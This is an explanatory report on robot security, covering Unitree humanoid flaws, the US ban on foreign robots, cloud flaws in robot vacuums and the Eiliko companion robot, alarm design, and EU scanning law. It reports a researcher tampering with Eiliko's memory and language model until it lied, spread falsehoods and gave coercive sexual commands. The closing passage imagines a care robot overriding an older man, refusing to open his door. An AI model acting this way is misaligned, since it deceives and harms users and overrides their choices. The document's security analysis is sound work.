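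In August 2026 Laflamme disclosed two flaws in the G1 EDU, a version of the humanoid that Unitree lists as a separate model. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), either flaw gives an attacker full control of the computer that moves the robot. An attacker can exploit one from the local network and the other from within Bluetooth range.

| Disclosed | Robots and versions | Type of flaw | Repair status |
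|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Go2, B2, G1, H1 | Unchecked text in Bluetooth set-up, with one key for every robot | Present in several software versions in 2025 |
| February 2026 | Go2 1.1.7 to 1.1.9, and 1.1.11 EDU | No identity check on messages from the local network | Likely to stay open in EDU versions |
| February 2026 | Go2 1.1.7 to 1.1.9, and 1.1.11 | Robot runs altered actions from the phone app | Unitree says 1.1.13 repairs it |
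| August 2026 | G1 EDU | Badly checked file location, reachable from the local network | No confirmed repaired version |
| August 2026 | G1 EDU | Memory error in Wi-Fi set-up, reachable over Bluetooth | Server check repaired in July; no confirmed repaired version for the robot |

Unitree told Laflamme that the network flaw in the Go2 EDU would probably remain because of the "nature and requirements" of the product. Customers presumably buy the EDU versions to run their own programs, and the same openness lets an intruder run programs too. A laboratory that buys one should assume that anything on the robot's network can control it.

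According to Novel Bits' *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026), the title of Laflamme's August disclosure, *UniBLEed*, describes control of "any" G1 within Bluetooth range without authentication. That claim was too broad by the time it appeared. The Hacker News reports that nobody has confirmed the flaws in models other than the G1 EDU. The attack also needed a secret key for the target robot. Until July, Unitree's server would give that key to anyone with a Unitree account, without checking whether they owned the robot.

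Unitree has since added this check. An attacker now needs either the key or an account linked to the robot, which should stop most strangers but not the violent partner in the flat, whose account is linked because he bought the robot. He could take full control of the robot's main computer, including any alarm software on it. A separate alarm module like the one described earlier would still work if it had no Bluetooth set-up of its own.

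### Robots that infect other robots

A robot with Bluetooth can attack other robots as well as be attacked. Makris and Finisterre warned in 2025 that UniPwn was "wormable", meaning an infected robot could scan for others nearby and take them over without human help. Laflamme tested this kind of spread in 2026 with two G1 robots in one room. The Hacker News says the July fix to Unitree's server blocks that exact demonstration.

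Such an attack should work even if the second robot is offline. The vulnerable program uses Bluetooth to set up Wi-Fi, so it has to listen for messages before the robot has joined a network. A Bluetooth radio that accepts messages is itself a network connection, even if it reaches only a few metres, so an owner who unplugs the router or refuses to enter a Wi-Fi password may wrongly believe that the robot has an air gap.

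The short range protects a robot only while nothing hostile comes near it. A hijacked robot can walk to its next target, and people also carry robots to repair shops and trade fairs. An offline robot could also leak a recording by passing it to an infected robot nearby, which could upload it the next time it had Wi-Fi.

How far an infection spreads depends mostly on how many robots meet. Suppose that an infected robot comes within range of k vulnerable robots before somebody repairs it, and infects each with probability p. The average number of new infections it causes is

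R = k × p

If R is below 1, the outbreak dies out after infecting an average of 1/(1 − R) robots, including the first. If R is above 1, it can keep growing until there are no robots left to infect.

A humanoid in a flat might only occasionally meet another vulnerable one. With k = 0.4 and p = 0.5, R is 0.2 and the average outbreak affects 1.25 robots. In a warehouse where each robot passes 20 others, the same p gives an R of 10, and one infected robot could quickly lead to the infection of every robot in the building. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a Bluetooth worm is currently a greater danger to warehouses, laboratories and robot shows than to homes. That would change if most flats in a building had the same model of robot.

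If the alert software ran on the robots' main computers, a worm could also set off or silence all their alarms at once.

### What an owner can do

An owner can't repair Unitree's software but can limit what the robot connects to. The options below are based on the connections the researchers found. The losses from each option are partly guesswork, because they depend on the robot's model and how the owner uses it.

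| Step | What it helps with | What it leaves open | What the owner probably loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the robot on its own network | Other devices in the home cannot attack it or listen to its camera, and it cannot attack them | Reports to the maker; Bluetooth attacks | App control from a phone on the main network |
| Block all outbound traffic at the router | Reports and recordings leaving through the home network | Bluetooth attacks; attacks from the same network | Automatic updates, online conversation, remote control |
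| Turn off Bluetooth | Attacks and infections from nearby | Anything that comes over Wi-Fi | Phone set-up and perhaps other app functions |
| Turn off every radio | All attacks by radio | Cables, memory sticks and people with a screwdriver | Everything above, and any alert by radio |

A separate network is the best place to start because it costs little. Many home routers can create a guest network, and some can stop the devices on it from contacting one another. This separation protects a household from its robot, but not one partner from the other, because whoever manages the router still controls both networks.

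Blocking outbound traffic is more effective against telemetry but also stops software fixes. The G1 uses the same two servers for telemetry and updates, so a rule that blocks only telemetry would be difficult to write. Blocking individual addresses may also stop working, since an update could give the robot new ones. It is safer to block everything and then allow only the connections the owner needs.

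The owner could lift the block for an hour whenever Unitree releases a security update. At one report every five minutes, the robot would send about 12 reports in that hour, or 55 kilobytes. That seems acceptable to fix a known vulnerability, provided the robot has not been saving recordings to send later. A router rule cannot block data sent over a robot's own mobile connection, which 1X's NEO has.

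Turning off Bluetooth would block two of the five attacks in the table, but if it is turned off only in software, an intruder who has taken over the main computer through Wi-Fi can turn it back on. A physical switch that cuts the radio's power would be more reliable, and robot makers could add one cheaply. Without one, an owner would have to open the case and disconnect the antenna or the chip, which might void the warranty.

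These measures conflict with the idea of an alarm that the owner cannot disable. An owner who has blocked every connection may not want a sealed modem inside the robot, even if the maker promises that it stays off until an emergency. The maker could make that promise easier to check by wiring a light to the modem's power supply, outside the main computer's control. Like a confirmation light, this light would have to be hidden from a violent partner.

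### Testimony in Congress

In March 2026, Shelton (2026), the chairman of the American humanoid maker Agility Robotics, told a US Senate subcommittee that two papers had found that a Chinese humanoid had both a flaw allowing remote takeover and a "phone home" function that continuously sent operational data to a remote server. He also praised Chinese robots as well designed and highly capable, and said that this humanoid had gone on sale in the United States for less than $20,000.

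Shelton did not name the robot, but Alias Robotics' *Our research on humanoid robot security made it to the U.S. Senate* identifies it as Unitree's. His phrase "operational data" fairly summarizes what the researchers recorded, and he did not claim that the robot sent video.

Two weeks later, the House held a hearing with Unitree and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in its title. The witnesses included Fenkell (2026) of Scale AI, an American AI company. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Industry Leaders Warn of Security Risks from PRC Technologies in U.S. Markets* (2026), a vice-president of Boston Dynamics, which makes the robot dog Spot, also testified. The security flaws are real, but Agility and Boston Dynamics both compete with Unitree, so they have a reason to favour trade restrictions over measures such as a security test that their own robots would also have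 to pass.

### The American ban on new foreign robots

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must approve most electronic devices before companies can sell them in the United States. On 28 July 2026 it added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment it considers an unacceptable security risk. In a fact sheet, the FCC (2026) explains that new models on the list cannot get approval, so nobody can import, market or sell them.

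The ban does not affect robots people already own, models the FCC approved earlier, or purchases by the federal government. Shops can therefore keep selling a G1 model if the FCC approved it before the ban, even though flaws in the G1 and other robots helped to justify the ban.

National security agencies made the security judgement, and the FCC has to follow it by law. The FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) quotes their determination, in which the agencies give two main reasons. Dependence on foreign robots could disrupt the economy and national security if supplies stopped. Connected robots could let hostile actors "surveil Americans", help foreign intelligence services or "remotely commandeer the robots".

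K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains that the determination cites incidents including the September 2025 takeover flaw, another flaw that exposed thousands of home robots through the internet in early 2026, and a possible backdoor in foreign robot dogs. Wireless Estimator's *FCC adds foreign-made robots, power inverters to covered list* describes a robot dog that connected to a remote-access service in China and was later found on the networks of MIT, Princeton and two other universities.

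According to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), the legal definition covers machines that move on the ground, operate at a distance from a person and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms). They must also have a sensor, controlling software and a connection of at least 200 kilobits per second. This includes robot vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers that meet these conditions, but the definition excludes cars, drones, underwater vehicles, medical devices and fixed industrial robots.

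A robot counts as foreign unless it is made in the United States and American parts account for more than 65% of the cost of its components. That threshold rises to 75% in 2029. A humanoid from Germany or Japan therefore counts as foreign, just like one from China.

A company has until 1 January 2028 to ask the Department of War for an exemption, called a Conditional Approval. It must disclose its ownership, its suppliers, and where it developed the robot's design and software. It must also describe its plans for manufacturing in the United States, including how many people it will hire and how much it will invest.

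The ban could have stopped robot makers from fixing security flaws, because FCC rules forbid companies to modify a device on the Covered List, even with a software patch. Sidley notes that the FCC suspended this rule for robots on the day of the ban, so makers can send updates that protect consumers until at least 1 January 2029. They still need a separate waiver to change hardware. If the suspension ends, the rule could stop makers from repairing flaws they know how to fix in millions of robot vacuums and other machines in American homes.

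### Objections to the ban

Hess (2026), in *Intel requests FCC waiver from US foreign robot ban*, reports that Intel, one of the companies affected, feared its machines would no longer receive equipment updates, which could hinder US chip production. Two days later, the FCC granted a one-year waiver to avoid disrupting the supply of American-made chips, according to Reuters' *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices* (2026). *Covered List Roundup*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, says that the FCC that week allowed hardware changes to a previously approved robot for the first time.

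The ban was meant to protect domestic industry from foreign disruption, but within three months the government had to shield Intel, a domestic chipmaker, from its effects. Intel has lawyers who can obtain a waiver, but a care home with a dozen foreign robots may not, and would have to rely on the robots' maker to request one.

Fiorillo (2026) had argued in testimony to a House committee in June that policy "can and should target specific companies" that threaten national security, alongside broader support for the American robot industry. The government instead banned the whole category. Policy Gradients' *Did the FCC just ban foreign robots* defends the ban as mainly a security measure, but also welcomes the protected market it creates for American manufacturers.

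Research could suffer too. The FCC has proposed cutting the number of foreign robots that a company may import for research and development from 4,000 to 40, according to K&L Gates. A company could still run security tests under that limit, since Laflamme and his colleague needed only one Go2. They bought theirs as ordinary customers, though, and independent researchers in the United States will find that harder when shops can't sell the new models.

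### Whether origin matches the risk

Most of the flaws in Unitree's robots are mistakes that programmers in any country could make. The company used one key for a whole fleet, trusted text that arrived over Bluetooth and failed to check who owned a robot. An American robot could have all three flaws and stay off the list, while a well-protected Japanese robot would need the Department of War's permission.

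The case for considering a robot's country of origin is stronger when the danger is the maker, or a government that can give the maker orders. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues point out that data on Chinese servers falls under Chinese cybersecurity law, which may give the state access. Updates add to the risk, because the maker can replace software after a laboratory has inspected it and found nothing wrong. No security test can rule out a harmful update later, so a government might reasonably ask whom it trusts to update machines with arms and cameras.

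Under the American rule, however, whether a robot counts as domestic depends on where it was assembled and what its parts cost. A robot assembled in Ohio from mostly American parts would count as domestic even if it ran Chinese software, reported to a server in Shanghai and received its updates from there. The Department of War asks about software only when a company seeks an exemption. An existing Commerce Department rule for connected cars comes closer to addressing this risk, because it covers links to China or Russia.

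The speed threshold is also much higher than telemetry requires. The G1's recorded reports average about 123 bits per second, so a connection of 100 kilobits per second, half the threshold, could carry about 800 times that much data. A robot with that connection would fall outside the legal definition but could still send reports about its household every few seconds. Live video would be difficult to send at that speed, and the threshold may have been set with video in mind.

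A more precise rule would cover every robot, wherever it was made. It could require a separate key for each robot, a published list of the servers it contacts, a physical switch for its radios, and security updates for a fixed number of years. For robots used near power stations or military bases, regulators could also check who controls the servers and the updates. Enforcing this rule would take more work than counting the cost of parts, because somebody would have to test the robots, and it would help American factories less. But testing would have revealed the G1's shared key before the robot went on sale.

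## Home robots controlled through the maker's servers

A flaw in a maker's server can let an attacker anywhere in the world control every robot the company has sold, whereas an attack over Bluetooth works only from nearby. Home robots usually need the maker's server to pass on commands from the owner's phone, and many also rely on it for their AI. In October 2026 The Verge published an investigation of Energize Lab, which makes Eiliko, a small robot that chats with children and adults.

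### What the Eiliko robots exposed

Sammy Azdoufal could open 13 million conversations, about 190 for each of the 68,000 robots. Energize Lab's software had analysed them to build profiles of the users, including more than 31,000 children, according to TechSpot. The profiles listed names, birthdays, jobs, relationships and personality traits, and the company stored them with email addresses. One described a 52-year-old woman who "has difficulty trusting family members" and "currently feels isolated", details a scammer could exploit. When Azdoufal searched the database for "suicide", he found passages from users asking about death.

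LiFO's *Το ρομπότ που άκουγε τα μυστικά των παιδιών είχε 13 εκατομμύρια συνομιλίες* (2026) reports that the journalist Sean Hollister asked an Eiliko robot whether it told anyone else what it heard. It replied, "Your secrets are safe with me," but Azdoufal had a complete transcript of the conversation within minutes. Some photographs of children and short sound recordings could be accessed without a break-in, because the company kept them at public web addresses.

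Azdoufal could also change what the reporter's Eiliko said by remotely editing its memory and adjusting its language model. The robot began calling the reporter Martha, invented a car crash that had killed both parents, and argued that the Earth is flat. Some safeguards still worked, as it warned against getting into a stranger's car, but in a later test it delivered sexually explicit, coercive commands. Azdoufal said an attacker could make such changes to the whole fleet at once. A care robot altered this way could tell someone who had fallen that help was coming when nobody had called for it.

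TechSpot reports that Energize Lab would not answer questions about the exposed data. Owners therefore have little way of knowing whether anyone else copied their conversations. They can disconnect the robot, but this does not delete data the company has already stored.

### How one account can reach every robot

A server should check two things before it passes on a command. Authentication establishes who is connecting, and authorisation establishes whether that person may control that particular robot. Suppose Ana owns robots 1 and 2, and Ben owns robot 3:

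| Request | Server that checks only the login | Server that also checks ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Ana commands robot 1 | Allows it | Allows it |
| Ana commands robot 3 | Allows it | Refuses |
| Ben commands robot 1 | Allows it | Refuses |
| Someone with no account commands robot 3 | Refuses | Refuses |

Ben can reach Ana's robot on the first server by logging in as himself and changing the robot number in his message from 3 to 1. A stronger password wouldn't protect Ana's robot, because Ben never uses her account. An attacker doesn't need to steal an account, since anyone who buys a robot gets one.

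The number of wrong pairings of owner and robot grows quickly. Two owners and three robots make six possible pairings, of which three should work. If 68,000 people own one robot each, 68,000 pairings should work, but a server that checks only the login would accept about 4.6 billion.

Azdoufal had found a flaw of this type months earlier in the Romo, a robot vacuum from the Chinese company DJI. He wanted to steer his own with a PlayStation controller and used an AI coding assistant to work out how it communicated with DJI's servers. According to Fortune (2026), he extracted a security token meant to prove he owned one vacuum, but the servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000. A missing ownership check would also explain how he reached the whole Eiliko fleet, although other server flaws could have the same effect.

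### Vacuums from DJI, Shark and Ecovacs

The DJI token gave access to live camera feeds, microphones and floor plans, according to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*. Azdoufal reported the problem to The Verge, which contacted DJI. Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army* (2026) describes a test with a Verge journalist's vacuum. With only its 14-digit serial number, Azdoufal could find the robot, see that it was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left, and produce an accurate map of the home from another country.

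Encrypting the link between vacuum and server did not prevent this. According to 3DTested, Azdoufal pointed out that DJI stored the data as plain text, which anyone with access to the server could read. A padlock symbol in an app usually shows only that the link is encrypted.

Each Shark vacuum had its own digital certificate, a file that proves a device's identity, but the certificate's permissions were far too broad. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that a researcher known as tokay0 bought two vacuums and used the certificate from one to control the other. On models with the right hardware, he could also view the live camera and get the stored map and Wi-Fi password. He then watched one region of Shark's cloud service for 24 hours and saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers. About 674,000 of those devices sent the kind of reply associated with the command feature, but he did not try to control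 them.

These were researchers' demonstrations, but strangers have also used such access against people at home. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported in October 2024 that intruders had taken over Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuums in several American cities that May and shouted racist abuse through the speaker of one in Minnesota. Ecovacs blamed passwords that customers had reused on other sites. Researchers had already shown a second weakness. Only the phone app checked the camera's PIN, so an attacker who bypassed the app did not need the PIN.

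| Robot | Made public | Robots within reach | Repair status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecovacs Deebot X2 | 2024 | Unknown | Company promised a security update for November 2024 |
| DJI Romo | February 2026 | Nearly 7,000 in 24 countries | Two problems still open that month, including video without a PIN |
| Shark vacuums | July 2026 | Perhaps 674,000 in one region | Repaired on 20 July 2026 |
| Energize Lab Eiliko | October 2026 | About 68,000 | Company would not answer questions |

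The maker can repair a server flaw for everybody at once, which is an advantage over flaws in the robots themselves. SharkNinja, the vacuums' maker, changed its cloud service, and owners had nothing to install. But Olivier (2026) reports in *Une faille transforme des aspirateurs Shark en espions à roulettes* that the researcher had alerted the company in March, so the repair took about four months. Owners can't speed up or check such a repair.

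The maker's control over the robots is also a risk. 3DTested reports that an engineer found his iLife A11 vacuum was sending logs to its manufacturer. After he blocked the logs on his home network, the maker sent a command that disabled the vacuum, presumably over a connection he had left open. An alarm that accepted a similar command would be only as reliable as the server that could send it, and one intruder on that server could switch off a whole fleet's alarms.

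### A database of robot flaws

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched an open database of published flaws in robots, drones and their AI software, which the security firm VicOne helped build. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., the group's first analysis found that attackers could exploit 897 of 1,134 flaws (79.1%) over a network or from nearby, for example by Bluetooth. Only eight required someone to touch the hardware. The other 229 presumably required an attacker to already have some access to the machine's software.

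The database has 255 records for robots specifically:

| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attack works over a network, with no login and no action by the user | 167 | 65.5% |
| Confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 | 49.8% |
| Possible serious effects on physical safety, in the group's judgement | 81 | 31.8% |

For AI software, the share of flaws with a confirmed fix is 90%. The gap is worrying, but some flaws may have been fixed without confirmation. For example, Laflamme says Unitree released software on 1 September that reportedly blocks his Bluetooth attack on the G1 EDU, but he has not checked it himself.

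Spain's cyber security agency, INCIBE, describes three serious flaws in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces use, and reports no solution. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could steer it or send an emergency stop without logging in. Another flaw let an attacker on the local network cut off the real operator and prevent them from regaining control.

The percentages describe published flaws, so they do not give the chance that a particular robot is vulnerable. Researchers may also find more network flaws because they look for them, and testing a robot's Wi-Fi is easier than taking the robot apart. Flaws in makers' servers could well be missing from the database, because a company can repair one without telling its customers. It may therefore understate the kind of danger that Eiliko's owners faced.

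### The server that would receive the alarms

The sealed module described earlier protects only the robot's end of the alarm channel. Its messages go to a monitoring firm, which would probably use one server for thousands of homes. That server would hold every robot's identity, location and alarm history. Someone who broke into it could attack all the robots' alarms without breaking into any of the modules.

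Someone who could only read the records could still do harm. The records would show which homes had called for help, and perhaps which belonged to older people living alone. Suppose the woman in the flat leaves her violent partner and takes the robot with her, but he still has the box, which shows the robot's serial number. If the server has a flaw like DJI's, he could use the number to find her new address.

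An ownership check would not protect her, because the robot is registered to him. She would need a way to remove him from the record, such as a reset button on the robot that cancels every earlier account. A thief could also use the button, but theft seems a smaller problem than leaving a man who knows where she lives with access to the robot.

An intruder who could change the records could replace an address or mark a real alert as a test. Digital signatures help with forged alerts, provided the operator's computer checks them itself instead of relying on the server. They cannot stop the server from discarding a real alert, but each message contains a counter, so an operator who receives message 41 and then message 43 knows that 42 is missing. With hourly test messages, though, the operator might not see the gap for an hour.

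The firm could also keep customers' accounts off the receiving server. A customer who wants to change a contact would use a separate website, and staff would confirm the change before copying it to the receiving server. This would be slow and slightly inconvenient, but nobody could use a customer's login to reach other people's alarms.

### Separate keys, less data and shorter storage

If each robot has its own key, a thief who steals one key can imitate only that robot. Shark's certificates show that the server must also limit what each key can do. For an alarm, the server can let each key submit messages for its own robot but not read anything or send commands.

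For decades, mobile networks have given each SIM card its own secret key, so copying one card does not let a thief imitate the others. But the network operator keeps a copy of every key to check the cards, and anyone who stole that list could imitate any card on it. Digital signatures avoid this weakness. The robot signs each alert with a private key that never leaves the module. The server stores only a matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them, so a thief who copied every robot's public key still could not forge an alert. At 32 bytes each, the public keys for 68,000 robots would take up about 2.2 megabytes.

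The server can also store less data. eCall sends a short, fixed message that cannot include a driver's conversations. A robot's alarm could go further by encrypting the home address, so that the server could relay the alert but only the operator's computer could read the address. The module would have to store the address, however, and an ambulance could go to the wrong flat if the household moved without updating it. With registered beacons, a phone call resolves most false alerts, so some contact details are worth keeping centrally, but they can be stored on a separate computer that staff consult only after an alert arrives.

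Deleting old alerts limits what a thief can take in one visit. If N robots each send one alert every T days on average, and the firm keeps each alert for D days, the server holds about

N × D / T alerts

If the firm's 68,000 robots each sent one alert every 10,000 days on average, it would hold about 12,400 alerts if it kept them for five years, and 204 if it deleted them after 30 days. eCall has a stricter rule, which requires data to be deleted as soon as it is no longer needed for the emergency.

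In the kitchen case, deleting the record of an alert quickly may destroy the woman's only evidence of an assault. The firm could let her send a copy to a lawyer or a refuge before it deletes its own, as long as it does not send the offer to the account holder's phone.

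## Access built for the authorities and used by intruders

A robot alarm that contacts the police gives the authorities a privileged link to a home. Phone companies have maintained such links for decades because many countries require them to let investigators listen to suspects' calls. In 2004 intruders used this access to spy on the Greek prime minister, and in 2024 hackers broke into the wiretap systems of American phone companies. Two researchers in Sweden, Neziha Akalin and Alberto Giaretta, argue in *From Chat Control to Robot Control* that an EU law against child sexual abuse could push robot makers to build similar access into their products.

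### What the EU is negotiating

The European Commission proposed the law in May 2022. Under its version, a court could order a messaging or storage company to search its users' content for child abuse material. This included apps with end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. Critics nicknamed the proposal Chat Control.

A search could look for images that investigators have already confirmed as abuse, for new images, or for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. Software can find confirmed images by comparing users' files with a list. To find new images or grooming, it has to interpret the content, so it makes more mistakes. A robot's alarm involves a similar choice between a fixed sensor rule and an AI's judgement.

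EU governments in the Council dropped mandatory detection in November 2025. According to *CSAM Regulation* (Pingen, 2025), their version requires companies to assess the risk of abuse on their services and makes permanent the temporary rules that allow voluntary scanning. The European Parliament prefers compulsory searches, but only of specific users, according to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026).

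| Version | Who decides on a search | Whose private messages | What the search may look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2022 | A court, at an authority's request | Potentially everyone's on a service | Known images, new images, grooming |
| Council, November 2025 | The company | Potentially everyone's on a service | Known images, new images, grooming |
| Parliament, November 2026 | A judge | Those of specific users | Known images |

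The voluntary version could therefore expose far more people than Parliament's compulsory one. Paulic reports in *Political negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament* that Magnus Brunner, the home affairs commissioner, said he was disappointed by the Council's version and preferred Parliament's.

The temporary regime lapsed on 3 April 2026, after Parliament voted against extending it. Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue* reports that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced the next day that they would keep scanning. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reports that in July the EU restored the regime until April 2028 but exempted end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal.

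On 2 December, six days before they hoped to finish, negotiators still had no deal on the permanent law. They had provisionally agreed that it would not oblige companies to decrypt messages. But Ireland, which chairs the Council's talks, has proposed removing the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026). The German Bar Association warns that this could permit client-side scanning. Client-side scanning software checks content on the user's device before it is encrypted, so in a robot it would run on the same device as the camera.

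### The case for scanning

Supporters argue that scanning leads investigators to children who need rescuing. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations* reports that the head of Europol, the EU's police agency, expressed "grave concerns" when the temporary regime was about to lapse. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove abuse images, told the Irish government on 2 December that children's safety was at risk without a quick agreement (O'Keeffe, 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*).

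The charity also argues that matching known images is effective and preserves privacy, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community. This is the narrowest form of scanning that supporters defend, and probably the easiest to justify, because each match is to an image that somebody has already checked. But a coalition of children's rights groups also wants companies to be able to look for grooming, and France and Hungary insist on this in the talks.

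Spain's representative pointed out that Spanish groups had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. This is a good argument for searching TikTok, but a weaker one for searching private messages if the groups found the videos in public. In the first half of 2026, the Council's chair proposed a compromise that would have let authorities order searches of public content fairly easily, but required orders for private content to target specific users. It would also have let companies search private content on their own initiative, which Parliament opposed.

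Nearly 600 security and privacy scientists have urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning (Breyer, 2026, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*). Markéta Gregorová, the Greens' negotiator in Parliament, told Rudl that any law allowing mass surveillance would fail in court.

### How the law could reach a robot

Akalin and Giaretta's argument has five steps:

1. The proposal covers any publicly available service that allows a "direct interpersonal and interactive exchange of information" over a network, unless communication is only a minor extra.
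2. Some robots provide such a service. AV1, a small robot from the Norwegian company No Isolation, sits in a classroom in place of an absent child, who takes part in the lesson through it. More than 1,600 were active in Europe in December 2021. Robots that connect older people with their families or carers could also qualify.
3. Companies have to assess the risk of abuse on their service, including whatever risk remains after they have acted. No software catches everything, so some risk always remains and can justify further demands.
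4. Robot makers therefore have a reason to monitor what passes through their machines, even if nobody orders them to.
5. The monitoring system becomes a backdoor that attackers can use too.

The first two steps are fairly convincing for AV1, whose main purpose is communication. Akalin and Giaretta are less convincing when they suggest that a robot's automatic logs could bring its maker under the rules for storage companies. Those rules cover information that a company stores at a user's request, and users don't request automatic logs when they give a robot a task such as making tea.

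The 2026 negotiations have weakened the third step. In a June note, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2026), the Council's chair asked governments to accept wording that would not require authorities to evaluate the remaining risk. The chair also suggested deleting extra enforcement powers for cases where that risk was significant. Only services that target children or are exposed to a risk of abuse would have to make an assessment. A school robot would still need one, but a care robot for older people might not.

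Another draft clause, which the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in the spring, rules out any general duty to monitor users. Parliament also wanted to exclude audio, which could exempt a robot that only carries voice calls. Negotiators had not settled this by June.

The maker of a school robot might still choose scanning because it is easy to show to a regulator. But AV1 represents one child in one classroom, so strictly limiting who can connect would probably protect that child better than scanning the lesson.

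The paper also claims that selective detection is technically infeasible, because a company must collect everybody's messages to find the illegal ones. That is true when nobody knows whom to look for, but Parliament's version starts with a specific user.

The last step doesn't depend on this particular law. Akalin and Giaretta cite the shared key in Unitree's robots as an example of hidden access for maintenance or support. The key was dangerous, but it looks more like a programmer's shortcut than access built on purpose. Phone networks provide much better evidence because their tapping functions are deliberate.

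### The Greek phone taps

In August 2004, someone installed hidden software in Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges. It copied the calls of more than 100 people to 14 prepaid mobile phones. The targets included the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis, and several of his ministers. Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis reconstructed the operation in *The Athens Affair*, published in IEEE Spectrum in 2007.

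Ericsson made the exchanges, and its system for legal wiretaps had two parts. One copied a call and sent the copy elsewhere. The other let staff enter a warrant and kept a record of every tap. Vodafone had received the first part in a 2003 software upgrade but had not bought the second. The intruders activated the copying function directly, so there were no warrant records to expose them. Their software also hid itself from the exchange's operators.

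The intruders gave themselves away in January 2005, when they updated their software and some customers' text messages stopped arriving. Ericsson investigated and found the hidden program in March. Vodafone had it removed within days, which probably warned the intruders and destroyed evidence that could have helped identify them.

Nobody has established who the intruders were or whether they had help inside Vodafone. In 2015 Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for a man they linked to the CIA, but no trial followed. Costas Tsalikidis, who managed the company's network planning, died the day after Vodafone ordered the software's removal. The authorities treated his death as suicide, which his family disputes. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights found that Greece had not investigated the death properly.

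The case supports Akalin and Giaretta's warning, because the intruders used the function the police would have used. It also shows the danger of installing such a function without the part that records its use.

### Salt Typhoon and the American wiretap systems

A 1994 American law requires phone companies to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In October 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that hackers had accessed systems the companies use for these wiretaps. Microsoft calls the group Salt Typhoon, and American officials say it works for the Chinese government, which denies involvement.

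By the end of 2024, the White House had counted nine hacked American telecoms companies. In a joint statement that November, the FBI and CISA said the hackers had stolen customers' call records and intercepted the communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied information about court-ordered requests from law enforcement. China could learn from this information which of its suspected spies the FBI was watching.

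The role of the wiretap systems in the break-in is still disputed. According to official advisories, the hackers entered through known flaws in routers and similar equipment, so they may have reached the wiretap systems only after breaking in. The government has not said publicly whether the hackers used those systems to listen to calls. Salt Typhoon therefore shows that wiretap systems attract spies, but the Greek case is stronger evidence that spies can use them to listen.

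In December 2024 American officials recommended encrypted messaging, although the FBI had complained for years that encryption obstructs investigations. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that the 1994 law also obliges phone companies to secure their networks against intruders, but it withdrew the ruling in November 2025.

Two cases are too few to show how often intruders exploit access built for the police. Many phone companies have run wiretap systems for decades without a known breach, though a successful tap is hard to notice, and the Greek one was discovered by accident. *From Chat Control to Robot Control* claims that designers can hardly ever keep intruders out of such a system, which is more than this evidence supports. But a robot maker can conclude that it should avoid building a way to listen in without accepting that claim.

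### How far an alarm resembles a wiretap

An alarm that a violent partner cannot disable shares a weakness with the Greek exchanges, because it is a privileged link that the people it affects cannot inspect or switch off. If somebody misused it, the household might notice only when something else broke, as happened at Vodafone.

A wiretap copies whatever the target says for as long as the person in control wants, but the alarm module described earlier sends only a 16-byte message when something goes wrong and accepts no requests for more. Someone who took over its radio could block an alert but could not listen in on the kitchen, because the radio has no connection to the microphone.

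This protection depends partly on the speed of the link into the module. At 9,600 bits per second, the link can carry compressed speech, so an intruder who controlled both the main computer and the module could use it as a wiretap. A designer could slow the link to 10 bits per second. The 16-byte message would then take about 13 seconds, and a full day's data would be at most

10 × 86,400 / 8 = 108,000 bytes

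At 12,000 bits per second, a typical rate for a mobile phone call, this is enough for 72 seconds of speech. But if the robot converted speech to text, it could fit about 18,000 words into the same space at six bytes a word, roughly what one person says in a day. The slow link would prevent live listening but not the sending of transcripts, which the module's strict message format would have to block.

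An alarm with the silent listening mode described earlier is much closer to a wiretap. Software could start that mode without anyone pressing the button, just as the Greek intruders started taps without a warrant. To prevent this, the button should physically connect the microphone to its power, and a mechanical timer could disconnect it after, say, 15 minutes. The Greek case also suggests that the module should keep its own record of each use and that the operator should not be able to delete it.

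### How an alarm's purpose could widen

The American wiretap law originally applied to telephone companies. In 2005 the FCC extended it to broadband providers and some internet phone services. This was a reasonable response to people making calls online, but it also put a tapping function into networks that had not needed one. The EU's exemption for voluntary scanning began in 2021 as a temporary measure. By April 2028 it will have been in force for more than six years, apart from the gap in 2026, and the Council wants to make it permanent.

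Akalin and Giaretta imagine the same process with a care robot. Frank, a lonely older man, jokes about skipping his pills, and the robot tells him it has shared this with his healthcare provider. Later it refuses to open the door because going out might be unsafe. Each step has a plausible medical reason, but Frank no longer wants the robot around.

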